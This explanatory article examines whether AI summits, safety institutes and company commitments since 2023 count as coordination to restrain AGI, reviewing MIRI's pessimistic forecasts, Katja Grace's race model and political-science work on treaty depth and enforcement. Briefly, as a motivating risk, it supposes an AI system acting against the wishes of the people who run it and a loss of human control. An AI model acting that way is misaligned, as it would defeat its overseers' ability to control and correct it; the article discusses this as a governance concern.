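# Whether AI summits and safety institutes count as coordination to restrain AGI

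## The summits, the institutes and the question they raise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. Since 2023, governments have held international summits on the systems that may lead to AGI, founded public institutes to test those systems, and collected safety promises from the companies that build them. They have not agreed on a binding international limit on building AGI. Well before the first summit, some researchers predicted that the world would not coordinate to restrain AGI. People disagree about whether the summits, institutes and promises count against that prediction.

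### AGI, frontier AI and the case for restraint

The term AGI does not appear in the declarations that governments issued at the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits. Officials mostly speak of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union placed the frontier at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in November 2023 was far behind it by the end of 2026, so a rule about frontier AI applies to increasingly capable models without limiting how capable they can become. AGI, by contrast, is meant as a fixed level of ability, though people disagree about how to recognise it. The newest proposals often concern superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and a ban on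 it could leave AGI legal.

The case for restraint starts from the worry that people could misuse a very capable system, for instance to attack computer networks or design a pathogen, or that the system could act against the wishes of the people who run it. Researchers treat the second danger as a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI's aims match what people intend. The governments at Bletchley named both dangers and wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also conceded that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict.

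Some researchers think these worries call for more than safety research. They want developers to slow down or stop, because they expect AI's abilities to advance faster than the methods for checking and controlling it. The idea now has supporters inside the industry. Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a concrete standard.

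*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports a related proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November 2026. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to loosen that limit as confidence in safety methods grows. They argue that even if alignment succeeds, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, considers a conditional limit too weak and wants governments to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot.

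Most proposals for restraint call for coordination because restraint is hard to practise alone. A company that pauses bears all the disadvantages of pausing, while everyone shares the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, which shrinks to very little if a rival carries on. States face the same problem. Fauchet writes that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them" and concludes that only a global agreement will work. The argument is somewhat weaker if developers come to believe that AGI would ruin the winner too, since then nobody gains by arriving first. But as long as even one leading developer thinks it can win safely, the others have a reason to keep going.

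### The record in outline

The main summits form a single series, with a new host each time:

- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023. The United States and China both joined the declaration, and the participants agreed to meet again.
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement a day later, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
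- Paris, 10–11 February 2025. The list that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has 58 countries, China among them, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, as ThePrint reported.
- New Delhi, February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations as endorsing a declaration built around voluntary initiatives.
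- Geneva, 21–22 June 2027. The Swiss government counts this as the fifth summit and has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported.

Governments also acted outside this series in 2026. The World AI Conference in Shanghai in July included a signing ceremony for an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the chair's statement (ifeng, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）*, 2026). That same month, Brookings interpreted the summer's meetings as a sign that the two leading AI powers were drifting apart (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body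 (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

On 9 November, a smaller group signed a new declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories named loss of control over AI as a risk. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

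The first safety institutes date from around the time of the Bletchley summit. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever it is now called. Britain launched what it billed as the world's first on 2 November 2023, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). The United States and Singapore set up theirs around the same time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. On 21 November 2024, bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched an international network in San Francisco. China is not a member. The members described themselves as "technical organisations" in their mission statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In 2026 they finished their first joint guidance on how to test AI models, according to AISI's *International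 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The word "safety" has become rarer in official names. Bletchley hosted an AI Safety Summit, Paris an AI Action Summit and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit. In December 2025 the institutes renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Names are weak evidence of what officials do, and several of the institutes still study dangerous capabilities.

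Companies began making voluntary safety commitments before the first summit. Seven made them to the US government in July 2023, and eight more did so in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Companies made more voluntary commitments at New Delhi in 2026, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

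### Four kinds of instrument

The instruments differ a good deal in who takes on a duty and what happens to a party that fails to meet it, though news reports tend to call them all "agreements".

A declaration is a joint statement of views and intentions, usually by governments, and it creates no legal duty. A government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. Because so little depends on the exact text, official records can be inconsistent. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries supporting the New Delhi declaration when it came out, four fewer than India's foreign ministry lists. The November 2026 Paris declaration exists in two official versions. In the Dutch version, the signatories want urgent results on several things, including "verification". That word is missing from the same passage in the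 Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian version also invites further endorsements and lists six states, while the Dutch version lists nine. In a treaty, negotiators could spend months on the word "verification" alone. Declarations can still lead to action. The governments at Bletchley resolved to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, and a year later the institutes launched their network.

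A voluntary commitment is a promise about one's own conduct, and in this field most come from companies. It can be far more specific than a declaration. The companies at Seoul promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company was to define those thresholds itself, with input from governments "as appropriate", and signing alone does not make the commitment legally binding.

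Even people who welcomed the promises treated them as a beginning. The White House called its 2023 set a "bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this first step had to lead to binding regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner and one of the most prominent scientists to warn about advanced AI, said much the same about the Seoul commitments.

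Regulators and courts can enforce domestic law with fines and orders. A country can require foreign companies to follow its rules before they sell there, but it has little power to stop them from training a model in their home country. A later legislature can also repeal what an earlier one passed. Declarations sometimes rely on domestic law for their force. For example, the November 2026 Paris signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so what they promised depends on each country's standards.

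A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law once they have consented to it, normally by ratification. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections to verify this. States enforce treaties on one another through inspections, sanctions and the threat of responding in kind, because there is no world police force to do it, and a state can usually withdraw. Some treaties only set up an organisation, with members, a budget and voting rules, and a treaty like that would leave every AI developer as free as before. Lawyers have begun to press for more international law on AI. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from technology executives require urgent international legal efforts.

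The important distinction for the prediction about AGI is between soft cooperation and a binding limit. Soft cooperation covers joint statements, shared research and voluntary promises, none of them legally binding. A binding limit legally prohibits building or deploying AI beyond some threshold, with consequences for violations. One country can impose a binding limit on the companies within its jurisdiction. An international limit would require a treaty or an equivalent, such as matching laws in the few countries where the leading developers work.

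### The puzzle

Coordination pessimism is the view that states and companies will not jointly hold back AGI development in time. A forecaster could have taken this view in 2022, before any of the summits. By December 2026 there had been a great deal of soft cooperation, much of it with American and Chinese participation, but no binding international limit. On 2 December, Fauchet was still calling for a global agreement. Was the forecaster right, wrong or partly right?

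People can accept every date and signature above and still answer differently. Someone who took the forecast to mean that governments would ignore the danger, or that rivals would never sign the same text about it, will think it has done badly. Someone who took it to mean that governments would not stop or slow the construction of AGI will ask which developer has had to stop because of an international agreement. The words "in time" add another difficulty, because whether an agreement in 2027 would come early enough depends on when AGI arrives. Campaigners for restraint have had to take a view on this as events unfold. When world leaders at the United Nations called for a slower race in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) replied in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, that such calls were welcome but that the urgency of the situation required practical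 solutions.

The answer affects where people put their effort, because only a limited number of researchers, officials and donors work on extreme AI risk. If binding limits are out of reach, an extra year of work probably does more good in technical research that helps whoever builds AGI to build it safely, whether or not there is a race. If they are within reach, the same year might do more good in diplomacy, such as drafting terms, building support in national capitals, and keeping officials from rival states in contact. Too much optimism could tie up scarce people in talks that never restrain anyone. But people who are too pessimistic could help cause the failure they expect, because few will prepare a treaty that they believe nobody will sign.

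Some work serves both aims. Fauchet asks exactly what the limits would be, how they would be measured and enforced, and who would monitor compliance. Negotiators cannot settle those questions without engineers who can tell what a model can do and whether a distant data centre is training a more powerful one.

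## What the pessimists predicted

The pessimists' original texts are less definite than the name "coordination pessimism" suggests. The main ones come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, and his colleague Nate Soares wrote the most relevant statements between September 2021 and late 2022. Many people around them shared this outlook. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023, the conventional wisdom in the AI safety community was that a global pause had only a slim chance.

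These writers mostly discussed coordination in passing, while explaining why they worked on something else. Their remarks contain four separate claims:

- The attention claim: governments will not take extreme AI risk seriously before it is too late.
- The racing claim: once governments do pay attention, they will speed AGI up rather than restrain it.
- The limits claim: the leading states and developers will not accept binding limits on building AGI in time.
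- The containment claim: even agreed limits would fail, because the technology would spread to parties outside them.

The same events could easily prove some of these claims right and others wrong. The racing claim applies only once the attention claim has at least partly failed. Nobody can fully test the containment claim until somebody has agreed to limits.

### The group chat of September 2021

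In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from mostly anonymous participants in an online group chat. He called the situation "incredibly grim". When a participant asked whether the difficulty was mainly technical or social, he said it was technical. He argued that neither a handful of well-coordinated projects nor a handful of major governments could stop somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later", unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

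The participant answered that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky said he had not been considering a world in which humanity had "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a civilisation that stopped all progress in computing and made powerful computers only in a single hidden base, but he said "Earth was never going to go down that route". He concluded that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem".

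The participant probably has the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky's argument needs two premises. The technical premise is that nobody can, in the time available, align an AGI powerful enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one. The social premise is that there will be a next group. If either premise is false, the disaster does not follow, at least not on the same schedule. If alignment were easy, one careful project could use its AGI to stop the others, and if everyone held off, researchers would have as long as they needed. Calling the whole problem technical is reasonable shorthand for someone choosing what to work on, who can treat world politics as fixed. But fixing politics at "remotely plausible levels" is a strong forecast about coordination, and in that reply Yudkowsky supported it with little more than a contrast to his own fiction.

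His pessimism was also narrower than it first looks. In a later preface, written after another researcher reminded him that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, he said that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed like the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He worried about the period after the technology had spread further. In his scenario, DeepMind builds AGI first, and somebody else gets there a year later. If that is Anthropic, it might hold back too. Two years on, the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal the code from one another, and one of them runs the system at full power. Restraint by one or two leading laboratories is therefore only weak evidence against what he said in 2021, because he had partly allowed for it.

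### Attention and racing

It is hard to find anyone who made the attention claim explicitly. Perhaps the closest is a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its opening, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment, "or even try very hard". His prediction applies to researchers and companies as much as governments.

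The pessimists' later surprise is better evidence of what they had expected. Late in 2023 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" and submitted a *Written statement* for it (Bourgon, 2023). Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the forum by asking each guest for the probability that AI would lead to doomsday. MIRI admitted soon afterwards that at the start of that year it "would not have predicted this level of interest".

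The attention claim would be weakened if officials with real power spent money, staff time or political capital on the danger of losing control of AI, early enough for the results to be useful. Speeches are weaker evidence. By that standard the claim already looked doubtful by 2024, although some politicians still think it describes their colleagues. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public forum on the existential threat from AI on 30 April 2026 and said there that "there has been no serious discussion" of it, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). The forum is awkward evidence for either side, because Sanders's complaint about Congress supports the claim, while his decision to host the forum counts against it.

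The racing claim comes from the 2021 chat. A participant asked whether it was hopeless to stir up so much public fear that every AGI project became hard to run. Yudkowsky doubted that this would gain much time, perhaps three months or perhaps two years. He also expected the fear to turn into support for a government project, with officials telling the public "that's why We must have Our AGI first". The participant pointed out that public hostility had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this hostility had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and had driven the science into other countries.

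He said that governments would "maybe" race. He thought this more realistic than a panic that campaigners could steer exactly where they wanted, but even an unlikely outcome could meet that standard, and he did not say that a race was more likely than not. He predicted that fear of AI itself would feed the race, so a government that dismisses the danger and promotes AI for the sake of growth would not be an example, even if the effect on the pace of development were the same. The clearest evidence against his claim would be a government that publicly accepts the extreme risk and then slows its own leading developers, even though doing so somewhat harms its own interests.

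### Limits and containment

Soares made the most explicit case for the limits claim. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) describes advice he gave in early 2021 to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He told them to treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. If they could not get the world to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people, "you're not going to get coordination in the much harder case" of AI. The world was nowhere near such a ban, even though, by his account, the economic interest behind the research amounted to about half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool. The interests behind AI were enormous, and the argument for catastrophe was more abstract.

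Several readers objected. One listed cases in which governments had handled threats firmly, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. Another asked what the "valiant effort" on pandemics had consisted of, since nobody in the discussion had named a campaign or a policy paper. A defender of Soares replied that AGI was harder than anything on the list, so governments would have to do better than any government ever had.

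The absence of one ban is modest evidence, particularly if few people had pushed for it. Governments sometimes fail at an easy task and manage a harder one. Soares's comparison of economic interests is harder to answer, because most of the successes on the readers' list did not require anyone to give up a large profit.

The researcher Steven Byrnes reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) quotes him as writing that trying to slow AGI research through regulation "would fail", because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Both predictions would be wrong if, before anyone builds AGI, a binding limit and not just a draft or a promise took effect in the states where the leading developers work.

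Yudkowsky made the containment claim most fully in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", and Grace quotes the key passage. He argued that the world cannot just "decide not to build AGI", because AI training chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He expected that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could, and that weaker and weaker groups would then be able to do so with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors hold back together, he wrote, that "just delays this time limit", unless hardware and software progress both stop completely "across the whole Earth".

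Yudkowsky did not rule out a halt, but he said it would have to be extreme to work and that Earth was never going to go down that route. Together, these remarks imply that any limit governments might plausibly accept would be too weak.

In a passage that a reader quoted under Soares's post, Yudkowsky said a narrow supply chain for AI chips might make control easier, as the scarcity of uranium had helped with nuclear weapons. But he added that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, would "produce streams of gold" up to some unknown point at which it destroyed everything.

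The containment claim could be refuted only if the leading developers stopped under an agreement and no outsider caught up for several years. Until then, the best available evidence is how quickly followers close the gap. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" progress in algorithms might be 60-fold a year, far faster than many had expected. At that rate, a group copying an existing capability would need roughly a sixtieth of the computing power a year later, and a two-year head start would be worth very little. A halt that also covered research would presumably slow followers down, but nobody knows by how much.

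### Grace's case for trying

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, published her essay in December 2022 in response to what she saw as a double standard. She thought people worried about AI would happily spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, but would dismiss an agreement to slow down as too ambitious.

Grace points out that societies fairly often hold back valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Chinese authorities imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies. The same field came up in the 2021 chat,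 but Grace draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. She also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that binds everyone against their own interests. Norms, stigma and similar local laws can also lead people to make the same choice.

She then challenges the idea that AI development must be an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs both players ten. These are the average payoffs to one player:

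| Choices | No chance of doom | 50% chance of doom | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no chance of doom, building AGI is better whatever the rival does, which makes this an ordinary arms race. If doom is certain, building is always worse. With these payoffs, when the chance of doom is between 45% and 90%, the best choice is to copy the rival, building if it builds and holding off if it holds off.

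Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on how much a player loses from extinction. If the loss is 100 units instead of ten, the bottom of the range in which a player should copy its rival falls from 45% to about 8%, while the top stays at 90%. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. With a loss of ten units, a player who puts the chance at 5–10% should always race. With a loss of 100, a player at 5% should still race, but one at 10% should stop if the rival stops.

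The model shows that the pessimists' forecast does not follow from game theory alone, though the model does not show that coordination is likely. The forecast also depends on the heads of the leading laboratories staying unconvinced of the danger or doubting that rivals would stop.

Grace and Yudkowsky also differ over what a short delay is worth. Grace concedes that even huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years. In the chat Yudkowsky had asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?", although he conceded in a later preface that a year's delay was better than none. Grace answers that geopolitics and public opinion can change a lot in a year, so a one-year delay might lead to several more years. She calls it her "tentative guess" that slowing AI is a good idea, and mainly asks that people think about it properly.

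By April 2026 she was more impatient. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she named four lab leaders who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk while they build it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asks what exactly would stop a mutual pause if the four talked it over and decided on one. She accepts that they would also need China's leader, but asks whether none of them has his phone number and whether there is nothing he wants.

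People in the industry have since offered some answers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, cites "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country, and adds that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that to honour a promise to pause if others pause, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. He would rather have one company pause first and resume if nobody follows.

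In her question, Grace assumes that four capable people could settle the verification details if they tried. The employees' statement suggests that this work had still not been done in mid-2026, but it doesn't show that she is wrong. Her question began to seem less rhetorical that September, when Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new slowdown commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

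### How MIRI changed course

By then MIRI itself had been campaigning for an international halt for more than two years. In early 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by international agreement. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House briefing.

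MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024. Bourgon explained that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in a technical solution, because a halt would so obviously be difficult to agree on and enforce. But MIRI had since lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found the public and policymakers "more receptive to arguments about existential risk from AGI than we expected". It therefore put policy and communications ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. As a fallback, it proposed an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decided that they had to.

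MIRI had changed how it ranked its options more than it had become optimistic. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan seemed less likely still. MIRI had plainly changed its mind about the attention claim. Its view on the limits claim had also moved, from treating a halt as hardly worth pursuing to treating it as the best of several options that would probably fail. MIRI no longer based its strategy on Yudkowsky's 2021 premise that world politics was more or less fixed.

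In May 2024 MIRI stated its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a bestseller. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up the 2025 book in Congress in January 2026. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) found its talks with policymakers "meaningfully more productive" than a year before, but thought world leaders were still far from beginning to coordinate a response.

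MIRI's governance team has also drafted the kind of treaty that MIRI's founder once thought out of reach. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) outlined an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Scher acknowledged that verification would be hard, partly because benign and dangerous AI work can be difficult to distinguish. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a full draft. Its stated target is superintelligence, but halting dangerous advances in capability would probably also prevent much of the progress toward AGI.

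The draft bears on two of the four claims. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues judge that the agreement would be "technically sufficient to forestall" superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though further progress in AI could weaken it. A companion post from MIRI addresses the objection that some countries would stay outside the agreement and build the technology anyway. On this view, the containment problem is solvable for now but gets harder each year. On limits, Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does "not yet exist", which leaves open whether it will later. MIRI has also compiled a memo of Chinese statements, updated in October 2026, to show that Beijing has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

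### Missing dates and probabilities

Almost none of the forecasts gives a date. Yudkowsky's "three months or two years" starts when somebody first builds AGI, which could be any year. Soares said that coordination would not come and Byrnes that regulation would fail, but neither said by when. Lisa Thiergart came closest to a time limit. In a dissenting note to MIRI's new strategy, she expected more from influencing decision-makers at the laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulatory success in "the next 1–3 years", a period that ends in January 2027. But she was comparing two uses of MIRI's time and did not say how likely regulation was.

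Probabilities are nearly as scarce. Two appear in the replies to Soares's post. One reader quoted a comment that put the hope of getting the government to behave sanely about AGI at "10%?". Another cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of some prominent event causing mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. Neither is the probability of a binding limit. MIRI's "very unlikely" covers at least two steps, governments agreeing to a halt and the halt being enough, so it is unclear how likely MIRI thought the agreement was. Grace gave no probability of success either.

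The same people did give numbers for AGI itself. In 2021 Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median expected time to AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. These forecasts give the limits claim its only deadline, because "in time" means before AGI. By the median forecast, that deadline is about 2032. A treaty could refute the claim as early as next month, but going a year without one cannot confirm it.

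A hypothetical example shows how little four years can settle. Suppose that at the end of 2022 an optimist gave a 40% chance of a binding limit within ten years and a pessimist gave 5%, and that both thought it equally likely to come in any of those years. The optimist would then have given a 16% chance of a limit by the end of 2026 and an 84% chance of none, and the pessimist 2% and 98%. Seeing none favors the pessimist, but only by a factor of about 1.2. The factor would be even smaller if the optimist had expected governments to act mostly in the last years before AGI, when the danger would be most obvious.

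## What counts as coordination to restrain AGI

The optimist and the pessimist in that example could still disagree about whether a limit had been imposed. Suppose the leading AI states sign a treaty in 2028 that forbids training runs larger than anything their companies had planned. The optimist would count it as a success, and the pessimist would say that nobody had given anything up. Political scientists have argued about this same question for decades in the cases of tariffs, pollution and missiles, and most of their vocabulary works for AI too.

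### Harmony, cooperation and discord

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished harmony, discord and cooperation in his 1984 book *After Hegemony*. In harmony, the policies each party pursues for its own reasons happen to suit the others. In discord, the parties' policies conflict, and they either don't try to adjust them or try and fail. Cooperation also starts from actual or potential conflict, but the parties adjust their policies to take account of what the others want. By this definition, parties whose policies already suit each other are not cooperating, because they have nothing to adjust.

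If two governments each want their AI companies to guard their models against theft, and each would have ordered this alone, a joint statement on the subject records harmony. If one government delays a project because the other has promised to delay its own, they are cooperating. If the project is late because the chips arrived late, the delay has nothing to do with the other government. These cases are hard to tell apart from the signatures and delays alone, so one has to estimate what each government would have done without the other.

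Cooperation can also speed AI up. Two countries that pool their chips to build AGI sooner have adjusted to one another in Keohane's sense, so evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI does not by itself show that they will restrain it.

### Common rules and temptations to cheat

Some agreements are easy to keep because the parties only need a common rule. For example, two governments might need to choose a format for AI accident reports. The first prefers format A and the second prefers format B, but both mainly want to be able to read each other's reports. In each cell, the first number is the first government's payoff and the second number is the second government's.

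| | Second government uses A | Second government uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First government uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First government uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both governments have settled on A, the second government's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched alone, so it stays, although it would have preferred B. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the rules for international bank transfers, emergencies at sea and reporting nuclear accidents as real examples. Enforcement hardly matters in such cases, though Downs notes that a state that has grown stronger might break the rule to bargain for one it likes better.

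A Prisoner's Dilemma is harder. Two AI labs each decide whether to hold back or press on:

| | Second lab holds back | Second lab presses on |
|---|---|---|
| First lab holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First lab presses on | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first lab does better by pressing on whatever the second lab does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the second holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the second presses on. The same is true for the second lab, so both press on and get 1 when they could have had 3. Both would be better off with an agreement to hold back, but each would gain by breaking it, so something has to make cheating leave a lab worse off. If the labs face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to break the agreement if the other does.

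Grace's model of an AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when there is no chance of doom. When the chance of doom is in the middle range, each player does best to copy its rival, and the game falls between the two tables. In that range, a lab that was sure its rival would stop would want to stop too, so it needs reliable information about the rival more than it needs a threat of punishment. People who disagree about whether AI developers can coordinate may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AGI is. Game theory can't settle which game developers are in, and Downs makes the same point about international agreements in general.

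The kind of problem an agreement solves matters a good deal for the forecast about AGI. Two safety institutes that adopt the same method for testing models have probably solved a coordination game. Their success is weak evidence about whether their countries could keep a promise that each would gain by breaking.

### Depth, and why good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s, several scholars noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They concluded that enforcement matters much less than pessimists about world politics had thought. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply, but used a story about school orchestras to dispute the conclusion about enforcement.

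A high rate of compliance with treaties may only show that the treaties required little. A school board member who has cut music budgets might count the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. If the orchestras made about equally few, even though hers had given up 75% of their rehearsals, she still couldn't conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money, because her orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn where they would once have tried Mahler. States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their programmes, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

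Downs and colleagues therefore look at the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Whaling, an example from scholars on the other side of the debate, shows compliance without useful depth. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation on the day of signing or the trend before it as a rough substitute. By either measure, some celebrated arms agreements were shallow. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those they had started. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear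 weapons grow by 50–70%. The later START treaty looks much deeper because it cut warheads by about 40%, but by then the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. Downs and colleagues compare judging START by those cuts to measuring NATO's achievements by how much better Germany behaved after the war than during it.

Likewise, whether an AI lab slows down after signing an agreement doesn't by itself show whether the agreement restrained it. A lab may slow down because it has run short of money or electricity. The agreement may also have held back a lab that keeps training larger models, because the lab might have grown faster without it.

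Their tariff model shows why deeper treaties tend to have stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods and consider a treaty that would cut both tariffs by the same percentage. Each would gain from the treaty, but would gain more by cheating while the other complied. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for some number of periods. Both countries value a benefit one period away at 95% of the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.95).

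In this model, a 5% tariff cut needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

The standard arithmetic of repeated games makes this easier to see. A country that cheats gets a one-off gain and then loses the treaty's benefit in every period of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.95, losing it for one period costs 0.95 times the benefit, and losing it for two costs 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times. Each further period adds less:

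| Length of punishment | Largest gain from cheating it can deter, as a multiple of the treaty's benefit per period |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 |
| 2 periods | 1.85 |
| 10 periods | 7.6 |
| Permanent | 19 |

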